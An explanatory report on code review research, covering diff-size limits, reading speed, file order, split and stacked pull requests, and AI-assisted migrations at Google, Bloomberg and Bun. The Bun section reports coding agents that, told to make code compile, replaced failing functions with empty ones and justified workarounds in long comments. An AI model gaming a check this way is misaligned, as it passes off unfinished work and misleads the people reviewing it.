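The 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines per review, which is more than three times the maximum that Smart Bear recommends. The total also works out to 64,000 lines per developer in ten months. Both figures are high for newly written or edited code, although a few very large reviews could have raised the average.

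These figures would be easier to explain if the line count included whole files, not just changed lines. Jason Cohen, Smart Bear's founder, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that it was important "to include all lines in a file" for code review, because reviewers often find problems in comments. He was arguing against counting only executable code, so he may have meant all the changed lines. He did not explain which lines made up the 3.2 million.

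If Smart Bear counted whole files, the 400-line limit would not be equivalent to 400 changed lines in a GitHub pull request. A five-line fix in a 900-line file would have counted as a 900-line review, and its defect density would have been low simply because little of the file had changed.

### How the limit became a rule

People who repeat the finding have tended to state it more firmly. SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* now attributes the limit to how much information the brain can process at a time. Atlassian's *code review best practices* credits the finding to Cisco and adds that reviewers find most bugs in the first 200 lines. That is a separate claim about where in a review defects turn up, which a chart of defect density against diff size cannot show.

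*Modern Code Review*, a course text, says there are "rigid numerical limits" to human comprehension of code. It also cites a study of 212,687 pull requests in 82 open-source projects as evidence that reviewers find 66% to 75% of all defects in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. Even if accurate, this figure is not the rate at which reviewers detect defects in pull requests of that size, since it could be high because many pull requests are that size or because reviewers look at those the most. There is also some doubt about its source, because the abstract of *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale*, a paper with the same numbers of pull requests and projects, describes using language models to score the quality of pull requests rather than counting the defects reviewers caught.

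People now apply the limit to code written with AI. A blog post, *We 3.5x’d Our Pull Requests with AI*, reports that average pull request size rose from 232 to 817 lines, and uses the Cisco study to argue that reviews become less thorough as pull requests grow. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of reviews by people and by AI, counts more than 500 changed lines as a "review smell", a sign of a possibly poor review, using a rule adapted from earlier work.

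### Reading speed

The idea that reviewers should read slowly is much older than the Cisco study and has better support. At IBM, Michael Fagan developed formal inspections, in which about four people read a program and then go through it together in a meeting. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), he gave a rate of about 150 lines an hour for inspecting operating-system code and advised limiting meetings to two hours because most teams found errors less efficiently after that.

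Fagan could also estimate a detection rate, because he counted the errors that turned up after the inspections. In one business program of 4,439 statements, the design and code inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements and unit testing found another 8. Acceptance testing and six months of use turned up no more, so the inspections caught 82% of the known errors. The team inspected this program's code at about 540 statements an hour, more than three times the rate for operating-system code and a little above the limit that Smart Bear later set. If a team can catch most errors at that speed in simpler code, the right speed depends on the code.

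Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, examined speed more rigorously. They used two datasets, covering 371 and 246 programs, from the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers record their time and defects and review their own work. A slow reviewer may simply be a better programmer, so they adjusted for the developer's ability and other differences. Review speed still mattered for the share of defects removed. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, code reviews found more than half of the defects.

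That result is about the detection rate, so it avoids the main problem with the Cisco data. But it does not come from an experiment that assigned the programmers a speed. The programmers were also reading their own programs, whereas a person reviewing someone else's pull request first has to understand it, which many programmers at Microsoft described as the main difficulty.

Review speed rises with the size of a change if reviewers don't give larger changes proportionally more time, and there is some evidence that they don't. *DeputyDev* (2025), a report on a trial of an AI review assistant, found that the correlation between changed lines and review time was 0.095 in the test group and 0.004 and 0.052 in two control groups, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) found that projects did not accept or merge smaller pull requests any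 sooner.

If a reviewer spends an hour on every change, whatever its size, 1,000 new lines get the time that Kemerer and Paulk's figures would recommend for 200. But these studies timed reviews without observing the reviewers. If the times include hours when a pull request was waiting to be opened, they are weak evidence of reading speed.

### Experiments with planted defects

The most direct way to measure the detection rate is to add defects to a change and count how many of them reviewers find. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli did this in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019) with 50 participants, 46 of them professional developers. Each reviewed one small and two larger changes from an open-source program, with defects the researchers had added. The median participant spent 84 minutes.

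Participants found a significantly larger share of the defects in the small change. This is probably the best evidence for the common advice, since the researchers knew which defects they had planted and did not have to rely on density. The result agrees with a 1997 study of design inspections by Raz and Yaung, which Baum and colleagues cite. However, the larger changes were also more complex, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of lines from that of the difficulty of the code. With only three changes, it also could not show how the detection rate falls as size rises, or whether there is a limit at 200 or 400 lines.

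Baum and colleagues also tested participants' working memory, the capacity to hold and combine pieces of information for a short time. Participants with more of it were moderately better at finding what the researchers call delocalized defects, which a reader can find only, or much more easily, by combining several parts of the code. It made almost no difference for other defects. The fault in the shop's New arrivals box is delocalized, because the new `page_count` and the old workaround each look reasonable alone. One plausible reason large changes are harder to review is that the reviewer has more parts to hold in mind, which would affect delocalized defects the most.

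The researchers expected reviewers to work more efficiently when a tool showed related parts of a change together. The results leaned that way but were inconclusive, and the experiment had fewer participants than the researchers had calculated they needed.

### The last file in the list

GitHub and similar tools list changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a defect's position in that list affects reviewers' chances of finding it. They gave 106 developers a five-file change with one defect in the first file and another in the last, without telling them about the defects. They swapped the two files for some participants, chosen at random.

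One defect was in a function that gives discounts to members. The discounts were documented as starting at level 2, but the code started them at level 3. The other was in the shipping cost calculation, where a missing `break` statement caused the code to apply both the British rate and the default rate to parcels for the United Kingdom.

When the discount file came last, the odds that a reviewer found its defect were 64% lower than when it came first. For example, if half of the reviewers found it when the file came first (odds of 1 to 1), about 26% would find it when the file came last (odds of 0.36 to 1). Position made no difference for the missing `break`.

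Later researchers have not always reported this result accurately. For example, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) write in *Does Order Matter?* that reviewers were 64% more likely to detect bugs in the first file than in the last. This confuses odds with probability and leaves out the defect that showed no effect. A fairer summary is that reviewers were much worse at finding one of the two defects when it was in the last file.

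Fregnan and colleagues also recorded which files were on screen and found that participants spent significantly less time with the last file than with the first. Attention was uneven even though the change had fewer than 300 lines, well within the range that Smart Bear recommends. The experiment did not vary the size of the change, but a longer list of files presumably leaves more of them near the end.

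The same pattern appears in real projects. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, files near the top of the list received more comments, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as the number of lines added to each file. Some reviewers avoid this problem by choosing their own order. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which 44.6% of reviewers didn't follow alphabetical order, often because they started with the largest edits or the files related to the description.

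### Security defects in Chromium OS

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) used a case-control study, a method from medicine in which researchers start from the outcome and look back for what preceded it. They collected 516 reviews from Google's Chromium OS project in which a reviewer caught a security defect and 374 in which the reviewers missed one.

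Every change in the comparison contained a security defect, so harmless moved lines can't dilute the results as they dilute defect density. The researchers built a statistical model from 18 features of each review to see which ones distinguished reviews that caught the defect from reviews that missed it. Given one review of each kind, the model would score the one that caught the defect higher about 91% of the time. Reviewers were less likely to catch the defect when the change touched more directories, and more likely when the review took longer. To the researchers' surprise, developers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss it. They may have received harder changes, or had too many to review.

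The kinds of defects reviewers missed fit Baum's results on working memory. Reviewers tended to catch defects recognizable from a few lines, such as a wrong buffer size, and to miss those that require a wider view of the program, such as mistakes in how long it keeps a resource in use.

The two groups came from different sources, which weakens the comparison. The researchers found the successful reviews by searching for comments with security terms and reading those comments. They found the failures by tracing 239 security bugs in the project's bug tracker back to the changes that introduced them. Defects that nobody has found are in neither group. The result also concerns how widely a change spreads over the project rather than how many lines it has, and a 500-line change to one file may be easier to review than a 50-line change to ten directories.

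### Comments and later bugs in 330,000 pull requests

Rahman and colleagues examined 330,343 merged pull requests that changed at least two files, from 182 open-source projects in five languages. They reported in September 2026 that with each additional file in a pull request, the odds that any one file received a review comment fell by about 8.7%.

The odds that a particular file gets a comment are about a fifth as high in a pull request with 20 files as in one with three, because multiplying by 0.913 for each of the 17 additional files gives about 0.21. If comments are rare, the larger pull request would have nearly seven times as many files but only about 1.4 times as many files with a comment. This doesn't prove that reviewers skipped the rest, because they may have read a file and had no objection, and large pull requests often contain many files with the same trivial edit.

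The researchers then looked for bugs that reviewers had missed. They marked a file as having a "latent bug" if the next pull request that changed it included a commit that fixed a bug in the file, which they recognized by words such as "fix" and "crash" in the commit message. More than 60% of the files from pull requests with two or three files had a latent bug. The share was lower for mid-sized pull requests, at 35.1% for those with ten files, and rose again to more than 59% for those with 20 or more.

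Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small pull requests may give reviewers too little context. Another explanation is that many small pull requests repair code that is already troublesome, and the next change to such code is likely to be another repair. In that case the result reflects the files and has little to do with the quality of review.

The method is also rough because it attributes each bug to the previous pull request, though the bug may have been in the file for years before that. It marked 57.5% of the files, which is an implausibly high share for bugs that a recent review missed. The keyword search for bug-fixing commits is more reliable. Two people checked 384 commits by hand and agreed with it almost completely.

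Size was only weakly associated with later bugs overall, at 0.095 on a scale where 1 is a perfect association. The association with position in the list was also weak, as the share of marked files rose only from 56.7% in first place to 61.5% in thirtieth. The dip at ten files could come from a few projects with unusual habits, so it isn't a good reason to aim for ten-file pull requests. But the study does give some reason to doubt that a small pull request is automatically safe.

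### How far the claim holds

Reviewers probably don't find fewer defects in total as a diff grows. Baum and colleagues discuss a 2014 study of open-source projects, by Rigby and others, in which reviewers found more defects in larger changes. Their explanation is that a larger change contains more defects, but reviewers find a smaller share of them.

Teams should worry that reviewers find a smaller share of the defects in larger diffs. This effect is probably real for new code, though the evidence comes from one experiment on size and several studies of related factors, such as speed and the number of directories. Nobody has shown a threshold at 200 or 400 lines, since neither experiment compared a range of sizes. A line limit can still be convenient, but it is a poor guide to how hard a diff is to review. The shop's pull request with 800 moved lines would exceed either limit, but it would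 be easier to review than 390 lines of new pricing rules, which would pass the 400-line limit.

Almost all of this research concerns code that people wrote. The Cisco reviews ended in 2006 and the Chromium OS reviews in 2019, and the two experiments used changes that researchers had prepared before coding agents were common. Rahman's sample may contain some agent pull requests, but the published comparisons do not separate them. Reviewers of agent code have the same limits on memory and time, so they probably also miss more defects when a diff is larger or more spread out. The size of this effect may depend on the kinds of mistakes that agents make. Fregnan's participants found a missing `break` as often in the last file as in the first, but they were much less likely to find a discount that started one level too late when it was in the last file.

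## Does splitting a large change help the reviewer?

Splitting a large change probably helps reviewers when the edits are unrelated, but it can hurt when the edits make sense only together. There is little evidence that splitting helps reviewers find more defects. In the main controlled experiment on split pull requests, it reduced false alarms but did not increase the number of defects found.

### What makes a change hard besides its length

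Suppose the programmer who fixes `page_count` also renames a variable throughout the file. The diff now has 60 changed lines, and the reviewer has to find the five that make up the fix among the renames. Researchers call such a pull request a tangled change. Kent Beck, a programmer and writer on software development, recommends in *Structure & Behavior PRs* that a pull request change either the structure of the code or its behavior, never both. He expects reviewers to approve the structural ones quickly.

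Similarly, the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* requires that developers who move code to another file not modify it in the same patch (the kernel's term for a proposed change). This would help with the shop's 1,000-line pull request, which was mostly moved code. If the moved lines were in their own pull request, the reviewer would only need to check that they were unchanged, and could spend the time on the new code.

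A change can also be hard to review because it is spread out. Google's *Small CLs* ("CL" is short for changelist, Google's term for a proposed change) says that 200 lines in one file might be fine, but the same 200 lines across 50 files would usually be too much. Similarly, in the Chromium OS study, reviewers missed more security defects when a change touched more directories.

Some scattered edits have to stay in one pull request, though. If one pull request fixed `page_count` and another deleted the `+ 1` in the New arrivals box, customers would see an empty box until the team merged both. The Linux kernel documentation tells developers to put a single change in one patch even if it affects many files, and to make sure the kernel builds and runs after every patch in a series.

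### A stack of three pull requests

Stacked pull requests are a chain in which each one builds on the one before. Suppose 30 files in the shop call `page_count`, and some of them have workarounds like the one in the New arrivals box. An agent could replace the function in three steps:

| Pull request | Edit | Effect on the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds a new function, `count_pages`, which rounds up | None, because nothing calls it yet |
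| 2 | Switches all 30 files to `count_pages` and deletes the workarounds | Customers can reach the last product |
| 3 | Deletes `page_count` | None |

The agent creates the branch for pull request 1 from the main branch, the branch for 2 from 1's branch, and the branch for 3 from 2's. Each pull request proposes a merge into the branch below it, so its page shows only its own edits. The team merges from the bottom up. The author can start the next step before the previous one is approved. But if a reviewer asks to rename `count_pages`, the author has to carry the new name through the rest of the stack.

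The last step gives some protection against a forgotten caller. Any file that still imports `page_count` will fail as soon as Python loads it, so CI will probably catch the mistake. With the direct fix, a forgotten caller would leave the New arrivals box empty without an error.

But no single page shows the whole change. The reviewer of pull request 1 can check the arithmetic but sees a function that nothing calls yet. In pull request 2, 30 files call that function, but its code is not in the diff. If two people split the review, perhaps neither will check that the function and its callers fit together. The stack is also longer than the direct fix, because it adds a new function and later deletes another.

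The practice is common in projects that use Gerrit, a review tool that links dependent changes in a "relation chain". GitHub's support for stacks was still in private preview, according to *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (2026).

### An experiment with one pull request or two

Di Biase and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, had 28 people review the same code change, either as one pull request or split into two. Twelve were professional developers, six PhD students and ten master's students. The code came from JPacman, a Java game of about 3,000 lines. Before reviewing, each participant added three features to the game to get to know it.

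The change had about 100 lines in seven files. It gave one of the game's enemies a new behavior and moved a method that all the enemies had into their shared parent class. The researchers planted three defects in it. They randomly assigned 14 participants to review the whole change in one pull request and the other 14 to review it as two, one for the new behavior and one for the move. They balanced the groups by experience and prior knowledge of the game.

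| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, of 42 possible | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 831 seconds | 759 seconds | 0.66 |

The detection rate was 48% for the mixed pull request and 40% for the separate ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if splitting had no effect. Both groups took about 13 or 14 minutes and understood the purpose of the change equally well.

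Only the number of false alarms differed clearly. In one, a participant objected that a method was used in only one class, although other classes used it too. In screen recordings, participants with separate pull requests looked at the surrounding code more often, which may have helped them avoid such mistakes. But the researchers tested six hypotheses without adjusting for the number of tests, and the difference in false alarms (p = 0.03) would not be significant after the usual adjustment. There were only seven false alarms in total, so two or three careless reviewers could have produced the difference.

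With only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in detection. The change was also only about 100 lines, so reviewers may have had little trouble keeping it in mind even when it was tangled. A 1,000-line change might give a different result. Di Biase and colleagues still recommend separate pull requests, since the second one added no review time. They also cite what they call preliminary evidence from Tao and Kim (2015), whose student participants did better on review tasks when changes were separated and took about as long.

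### Do smaller pull requests merge sooner?

Teams also split changes to get them merged faster. For *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi collected 826,259 merged pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects, ten for each of ten programming languages. The Spearman correlation between a pull request's size and its time to merge was 0.26 overall, and across languages it ranged from 0.20 for TypeScript to 0.37 for Python. In eight projects that used the review tools Gerrit and Phabricator, it was between 0.13 and 0.30.

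Larger pull requests therefore took somewhat longer on average, but size is a poor predictor of how long a pull request will take. The researchers concluded that making changes smaller doesn't meaningfully speed up merging.

Time to merge includes waiting, so this result doesn't rule out that small changes are easier to read. The study also excluded rejected pull requests, and it compared different tasks rather than the same task submitted whole and split. Half the pull requests had 22 changed lines or fewer, so there was often nothing to split.

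If waiting takes up most of the time before a merge, splitting could delay a feature. The median pull request took about 17 hours to merge. Three small ones that each took that long, one after another, would take more than two days. A stack avoids some of this delay because reviewers can read all three at once.

### Published size limits

Google advises that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 is usually too large, but it leaves the decision to the reviewer, who may reject a change for its size alone. It defines a small change as one that does one thing, so it tells authors to keep tests in the same change as the code they test, even though this adds lines.

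The Linux kernel documentation defines size in much the same way. It calls for one logical change per patch and no more than about 15 patches at a time, and sets no general limit on lines. The kernel's rules for stable releases do set a 100-line limit, where the aim is to fix a published version without disturbing it.

Many programmers would accept reviews of far more than 100 lines. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (Kudrjavets and Rastogi, 2023) surveyed 75 people in autumn 2022, most of them with over ten years' experience, and the median answer for the largest acceptable review was 800 lines. The participants were volunteers, many of whom found the survey through social media. They may be willing to review more than they can review well.

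### When an agent does the splitting

Google warns authors that splitting a finished change can be a lot of work. The Linux kernel documentation's *Posting patches* calls it "a bit of an art", because the author has to divide the final code into steps that make sense, which are rarely the steps the author wrote it in. An agent removes most of this work. A delegator can ask for a stack in one sentence, and for a different division if the first is confusing.

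Splitting saves the reviewer much less work. There are as many lines to read, or slightly more, and the reviewer still has to put the feature back together to judge it. How hard this is depends on where the agent splits the change. Google describes two ways to split a change that adds multiplication and division to a calculator app. The author can split it horizontally, into the data model, the service and the buttons, or vertically, finishing multiplication before starting division. The vertical split is probably easier for a reviewer who did not assign the task, because they can judge a finished multiplication feature by itself, while a data model with no buttons makes sense only to someone who knows what is coming.

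The delegator can also divide the task before the agent starts. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reports that the programmers Armin Ronacher and Mitchell Hashimoto both describe giving agents pieces of work small enough to review. One practitioner quoted in the study creates "PR-sized chunks that I can review". Dividing the task has an advantage over splitting the finished change, because the person who chose the pieces knows what each one is for. It also prevents some tangled changes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that nearly 40% of agent pull requests combined several tasks, and it recommends giving an agent one small task at a time or asking for a sequence of pull requests.

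Most evidence on asking agents for small changes comes from companies describing their own practice. Bloomberg built Pomona, a system that scans code for quality problems and opens deliberately small pull requests to fix them. *Pomona* (2026) covers 39 pull requests for one team between mid-March and mid-June 2026, all of which the team merged or rejected. A team member started each one by hand because the team wanted to control how many arrived. The developers note that size is a limited measure of review effort and call for a better one. They did not compare the small pull requests with larger versions of the same work.

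Rootly, which sells software for handling outages, also asked agents for stacked pull requests. *Why we got rid of our small-PR rule* (2026) describes the results as "technically correct but contextually worse". Comments on the second pull request often depended on decisions in the fourth. Rootly also complained that the pull requests referred to code that did not yet exist in the base branch. In a well-made stack, each pull request is based on the previous one, so the missing code may have been partly due to how the agents built the stacks.

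Neither Bloomberg nor Rootly measured how many defects reviewers found, so neither shows whether splitting an agent's work helps reviewers find more of them.

### Moving the check to the release

Rootly dropped its rule requiring small pull requests after enforcing it for two years. Its engineers now argue that reviewers should judge a change by how much damage it could do, which they call its blast radius, rather than by its length. Each pull request gets a low, medium or high risk label. In Rootly's examples, a 3,000-line feature that only its own staff will see at first is low risk, while a 12-line change to the index of a database table with 50 million rows is high risk. Rewind, a backup company, has adopted the same approach, according to InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics* (2026).

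The 3,000-line feature is low risk because of a feature flag, a switch that turns part of a running program on or off without new code. The team merges the feature with the flag off, then turns it on for its own staff, a few customers, 10% of customers, and finally everyone. If something breaks at 10%, the team turns it off again.

The argument for this is that reviewers can't see many of the faults that agents introduce. Rousseau (2026), in *Stop trying to review AI's code faster*, gives an example from Rootly, where he is chief technology officer. An agent moving the company's feature flags from one system to another changed the wrong flag in the wrong system, which broke a feature for hours in staging, the company's test copy of the product. Rousseau says the code was correct and no review would have caught the mistake. He would spend the next hour of engineering time on monitoring and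 automatic rollback, which restores the previous version when errors rise, instead of on faster review.

The example supports his point about review, but the fault was in the flags, which are supposed to make large changes safe. Rousseau also cites the software company Intercom, where downtime from breaking changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. Intercom credited AI review, and the claim that the real cause was catching faults in production is Rousseau's own interpretation. He admits of Rootly's approach that "I won't claim it works yet". Rootly sells incident-response tools, so it benefits if other companies adopt its view.

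Gradual release also depends on someone noticing the fault. A crash shows up quickly in monitoring, but an empty New arrivals box raises no error, and a security hole may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. Turning the feature off also doesn't undo some damage, such as deleted data. Rootly accepts that changes to stored data need their own recovery plan.

A flag also protects customers only from the code behind it. If one of the 3,000 lines edits `page_count`, which the rest of the shop uses, that edit reaches every customer as soon as the team releases the merged code, even with the feature off. A reviewer has to be sure that the pull request contains no such line before calling it low risk, and that is hard to do by skimming. An agent could put its edits to shared code and stored data in a small, separate pull request and leave the rest of the feature in a long one behind the flag.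 The reviewer could then read the risky lines closely and the others more quickly.

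## How have companies reviewed automated changes across whole codebases?

Companies sometimes need to make one edit in thousands of files, for example to rename a function or move to a new library. Before language models, Google had one expert check the rule behind the edits while automated tests checked each piece. A language model's edits don't follow a fixed rule, so companies using these models have mostly had people read each change, though in one extreme case they relied mainly on tests. Nearly all the evidence comes from companies describing their own systems.

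### One rule, thousands of edits

Google keeps most of its code in a single repository. Any engineer can propose an edit to any file, but someone with approval rights over that file has to accept it. In the *Large-Scale Changes* chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, Wright explains how the company handles edits too widespread to submit all at once.

At Google, the engineer first writes a short document giving the reason for the change and the number of pieces it will produce. A committee of about a dozen experienced engineers reviews it. Google added this step because better tools had made it easy for one person to create work for reviewers all over the company. The committee rarely rejects a proposal, though it has turned down one to convert British spellings to American ones.

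A program then makes the edits. *Large-scale automated refactoring using ClangMR* (Wright, Jasper and colleagues, 2013) describes the tool Google built to do this for C++. ClangMR compiles the whole repository, holds the resulting syntax trees in memory across many machines, and applies the edit to them. A syntax tree records the structure of the code, so tools like this can tell a function call from the same word in a comment.

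Another system, Rosie, splits the result by project and owner into pieces that can be committed separately. One reason is that, according to Wright, engineers can easily trace a test failure in a change of 25 files but not in one of 10,000. Rosie runs every test that depends on the changed files, even indirectly. It ignores tests that have recently given inconsistent results, because Google trusts a machine-made edit more than an unreliable test. Rosie also limits how many pieces are outstanding at once.

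Google now sends a piece of a large-scale change to the owners of the affected project only when their knowledge of the code matters. It found that owners often gave these changes only a cursory look because they trusted the teams that sent them. If an owner doesn't respond, its Rosie tool adds more reviewers. Everything else goes to a "global approver", who can approve changes anywhere in the repository and knows the language or library involved. Global approvers use software to approve every piece that matches the expected pattern, and read only the exceptions, such as pieces with merge conflicts or tool failures.

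A global approver therefore judges the rule and the exceptions to it. This would work well for renaming the shop's `page_count`. Once the approver agrees with the new name, any piece that changes anything else is easy to spot.

The same method would be risky for the paging fix. Suppose a tool replaced `page_count` in all 30 files with a function that rounds up. Every edit would match the pattern, but the old workaround in one file would leave the New arrivals box empty, and the approver would have no reason to open that file. Google can rely on patterns partly because most of its large-scale changes have almost no effect on what the code does.

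*Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's work to prepare its software to run on Arm processors as well as x86 ones, a project in which much of the work could follow fixed rules. The researchers used a language model to sort the project's 38,156 commits by purpose, and 84% concerned build, packaging and test settings. These commits typically changed one line, and Google's system for large-scale changes generated 95% of them. The system generated only 1% of the 74 commits that replaced processor-specific instructions, and none of the 12 that corrected assumptions about the order of memory operations.

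Google can approve low-risk changes of this kind centrally, without asking each team. The project is another reason not to judge review effort by line count, since 19 trivial commits accounted for 32% of the changed lines. One of them deleted a 57,000-line tool that was no longer needed.

### When a language model makes the edits

Some migrations vary too much for a fixed rule to handle. Google Ads stored many of its ID numbers as 32-bit integers, which can't exceed about 2.1 billion, and needed to change them to 64-bit integers. The IDs appear in tens of thousands of places, often under ordinary variable names.

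*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented toy store to show why it is difficult to find all the code that a migration must change. One function reads the first bit of a toy's 32-bit ID by shifting the ID 31 places. If the IDs become 64-bit, the function has to shift them 63 places. The old code still compiles, and a search for the ID's name won't match the number 31.

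Their system looks for references to an ID every night and has a language model edit the files. Each edited file then has to pass six checks:

1. The model returned a usable answer.
2. The edit changed more than spacing.
3. The file still has valid syntax, and its structure has changed.
4. When asked, the model says the edit was necessary.
5. The code builds.
6. The tests pass.

The prompt also includes an instruction to test with IDs too large for 32 bits, because tests with small IDs could pass on unmigrated code. An engineer reviews every resulting change, corrects it where necessary, and sends it to the code's owners. People therefore review each change twice, whereas the global approver's software can accept a piece that nobody has read.

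Three developers migrated 39 IDs this way in twelve months, in 595 changes. The model wrote 36% of the changes alone, developers edited its work in another 38%, and they wrote the remaining 26% themselves. The model made 69% of the edits, measured by characters. Some of its failures were harmless, such as reformatting a file or adding comments, but a developer still had to deal with them.

*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the ID work, found that the model wrote 80% of the modifications that entered the codebase, but in most cases the engineer had to undo some edits that were wrong or unnecessary. All six checks are automatic, and a test suite can pass with an unnecessary edit in place, so the engineers' reading could catch edits that the checks missed.

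Both papers report that migration took an estimated 50% less total time than earlier migrations without a model. The papers share several authors and describe much the same work, so the second estimate does little to confirm the first. Both estimates came from the engineers doing the migration, and Ziftci and colleagues had no timing records. The three developers in their study had also helped shape the system through feedback.

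Nikolov and colleagues also describe moving old tests from JUnit3, a Java testing library, to its successor, JUnit4. In three months, Google migrated 5,359 files and modified more than 149,000 lines. The migration was limited by how fast engineers could review the changes, so the team capped how many it generated each week.

About 87% of the code the model wrote in that migration went into the repository unchanged, but this share alone doesn't show whether the edits were good or the review was light. Good edits are plausible for a simple conversion with a list of rules to follow. However, the owners of the tests received the changes through Google's system for large-scale changes, and Wright reports that owners often only skim what that system sends them.

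### Pull requests that nobody decides on

Google can send thousands of pieces of an automated change to one approver because its code is in one repository with one set of tools. When code is spread over many repositories, each repository usually gets its own pull request, and someone who works on it has to decide what to do with that request.

Dependency-update bots such as Dependabot and Renovate work this way. When a library that a project uses releases a new version, the bot opens a pull request that raises the version number, usually with the library's release notes in the description. For the shop, the diff might be one line that changes 2.3.1 to 2.4.0. The code that will behave differently is inside the library and does not appear in the diff, so the reviewer learns very little from reading it. The reviewer has to judge whether to trust the library's authors and whether the shop's own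 tests would expose a problem. Reviewers can also easily leave the pull request open if nothing seems broken.

*Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happens with migrations. Bloomberg used to publish instructions and ask each team to migrate its own code. In this project, a central team instead ran software that wrote the changes with help from a language model and sent pull requests to the teams. One campaign moved C++ projects to CMake, a common build tool, and the other changed how Python programs are packaged. The study counts pull requests opened by the end of April 2026 and what had happened to them by the end of June.

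| | C++ build files | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected by a developer | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

Most of the pull requests got no decision, even though the central team had already checked them in batches for obvious mistakes. Corchero and colleagues attribute this largely to the work of reviewing, testing and deploying a change that has no deadline and brings the receiving team little immediate benefit. The results may therefore not apply to urgent updates, such as security fixes.

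The difference between the two campaigns is probably largely due to what the pipeline could check before review. For C++, the model extracted information such as the list of source files, and fixed templates turned this into the new build files. The pipeline then built the project and ran its unit tests before opening the pull request. An error in a template had to be corrected only once for all projects.

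For Python, the model wrote the packaging changes itself. The pipeline could check that the package built and that a program still printed its help text, but a wrong choice of library might show up only when the team ran the program in production. The owners were being asked to take that risk. The C++ campaign had also started earlier and had a part-time engineer to support reviewers, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects of these differences.

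Some rejected pull requests were still useful. Developers rejected Python pull requests in 51 repositories, and in 34 of them the team later did the migration itself. Fourteen of those teams reused most of the generated changes. Developers often did the migration themselves because they could not push corrections to the bot's branch. Counting only merges would miss these migrations.

### Porting Bun to Rust

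Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser and includes a package manager and a test runner. Until 2026 it was written mostly in Zig, where programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to port 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May, with up to 64 agents working at once. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

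The pull request added more than a million lines. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour, reading it would take one person over two years of full-time work. Sumner instead put most of his effort into the process that produced the code.

Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and the agents turned this into a written guide. They also made a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner read both documents, then tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw none of the writer's reasoning and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. One of them caught code that compiled without errors but freed memory that another part of the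 program was still using and would have freed again.

When something went wrong repeatedly, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when asked to make everything compile, the agents began replacing functions that had errors with empty ones and adding long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

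The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks on each of the main operating systems. The tests are in TypeScript, so they could run against both the old program and the new one. Sumner merged the port once all the tests passed on every platform and he had confirmed that none were skipped. He held back the official release and first offered the new version as a preview.

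He says he compared a lot of the code side by side with the Zig original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. This was in effect a sample, although he doesn't say how large it was or how he chose it. Sampling can work well for mistakes that recur. If an agent made the same error in 5% of the 1,448 files, someone who read 60 files at random would have about a 95% chance of seeing it. For an error in only one file, the chance would be about 4%.

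Sumner reports 19 known regressions from the port, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` runs the code inside it in every build, but the Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from release builds along with the code inside it. That removed a call the development server needed. A person comparing the two lines could easily have approved them, and the debug build worked correctly.

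Another regression would have been easier to spot by reading the code. An agent had left a value of 64 where the original had 2,048, with a comment beside it describing it as a stand-in. The change sharply lowered the number of file names Bun could handle.

The account is obviously biased, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner works for Anthropic and used a pre-release Claude model. There is some outside evidence that Anthropic ships the port. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, searched the Claude Code program on his own machine in July and found an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust source files. His search doesn't show how many faults remain.

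Few projects could copy this method without a test suite as thorough as Bun's. The method also depends on having an old program to imitate, because the tests can then define correct behavior as whatever the old version did. The agents copied an off-by-one error from the Zig code, and it began to cause crashes only when the smaller limit made it reachable. If someone had faithfully ported the shop to Rust before fixing `page_count`, customers would still have been unable to find the last product.

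## How have engineers reviewed automated bug fixes?

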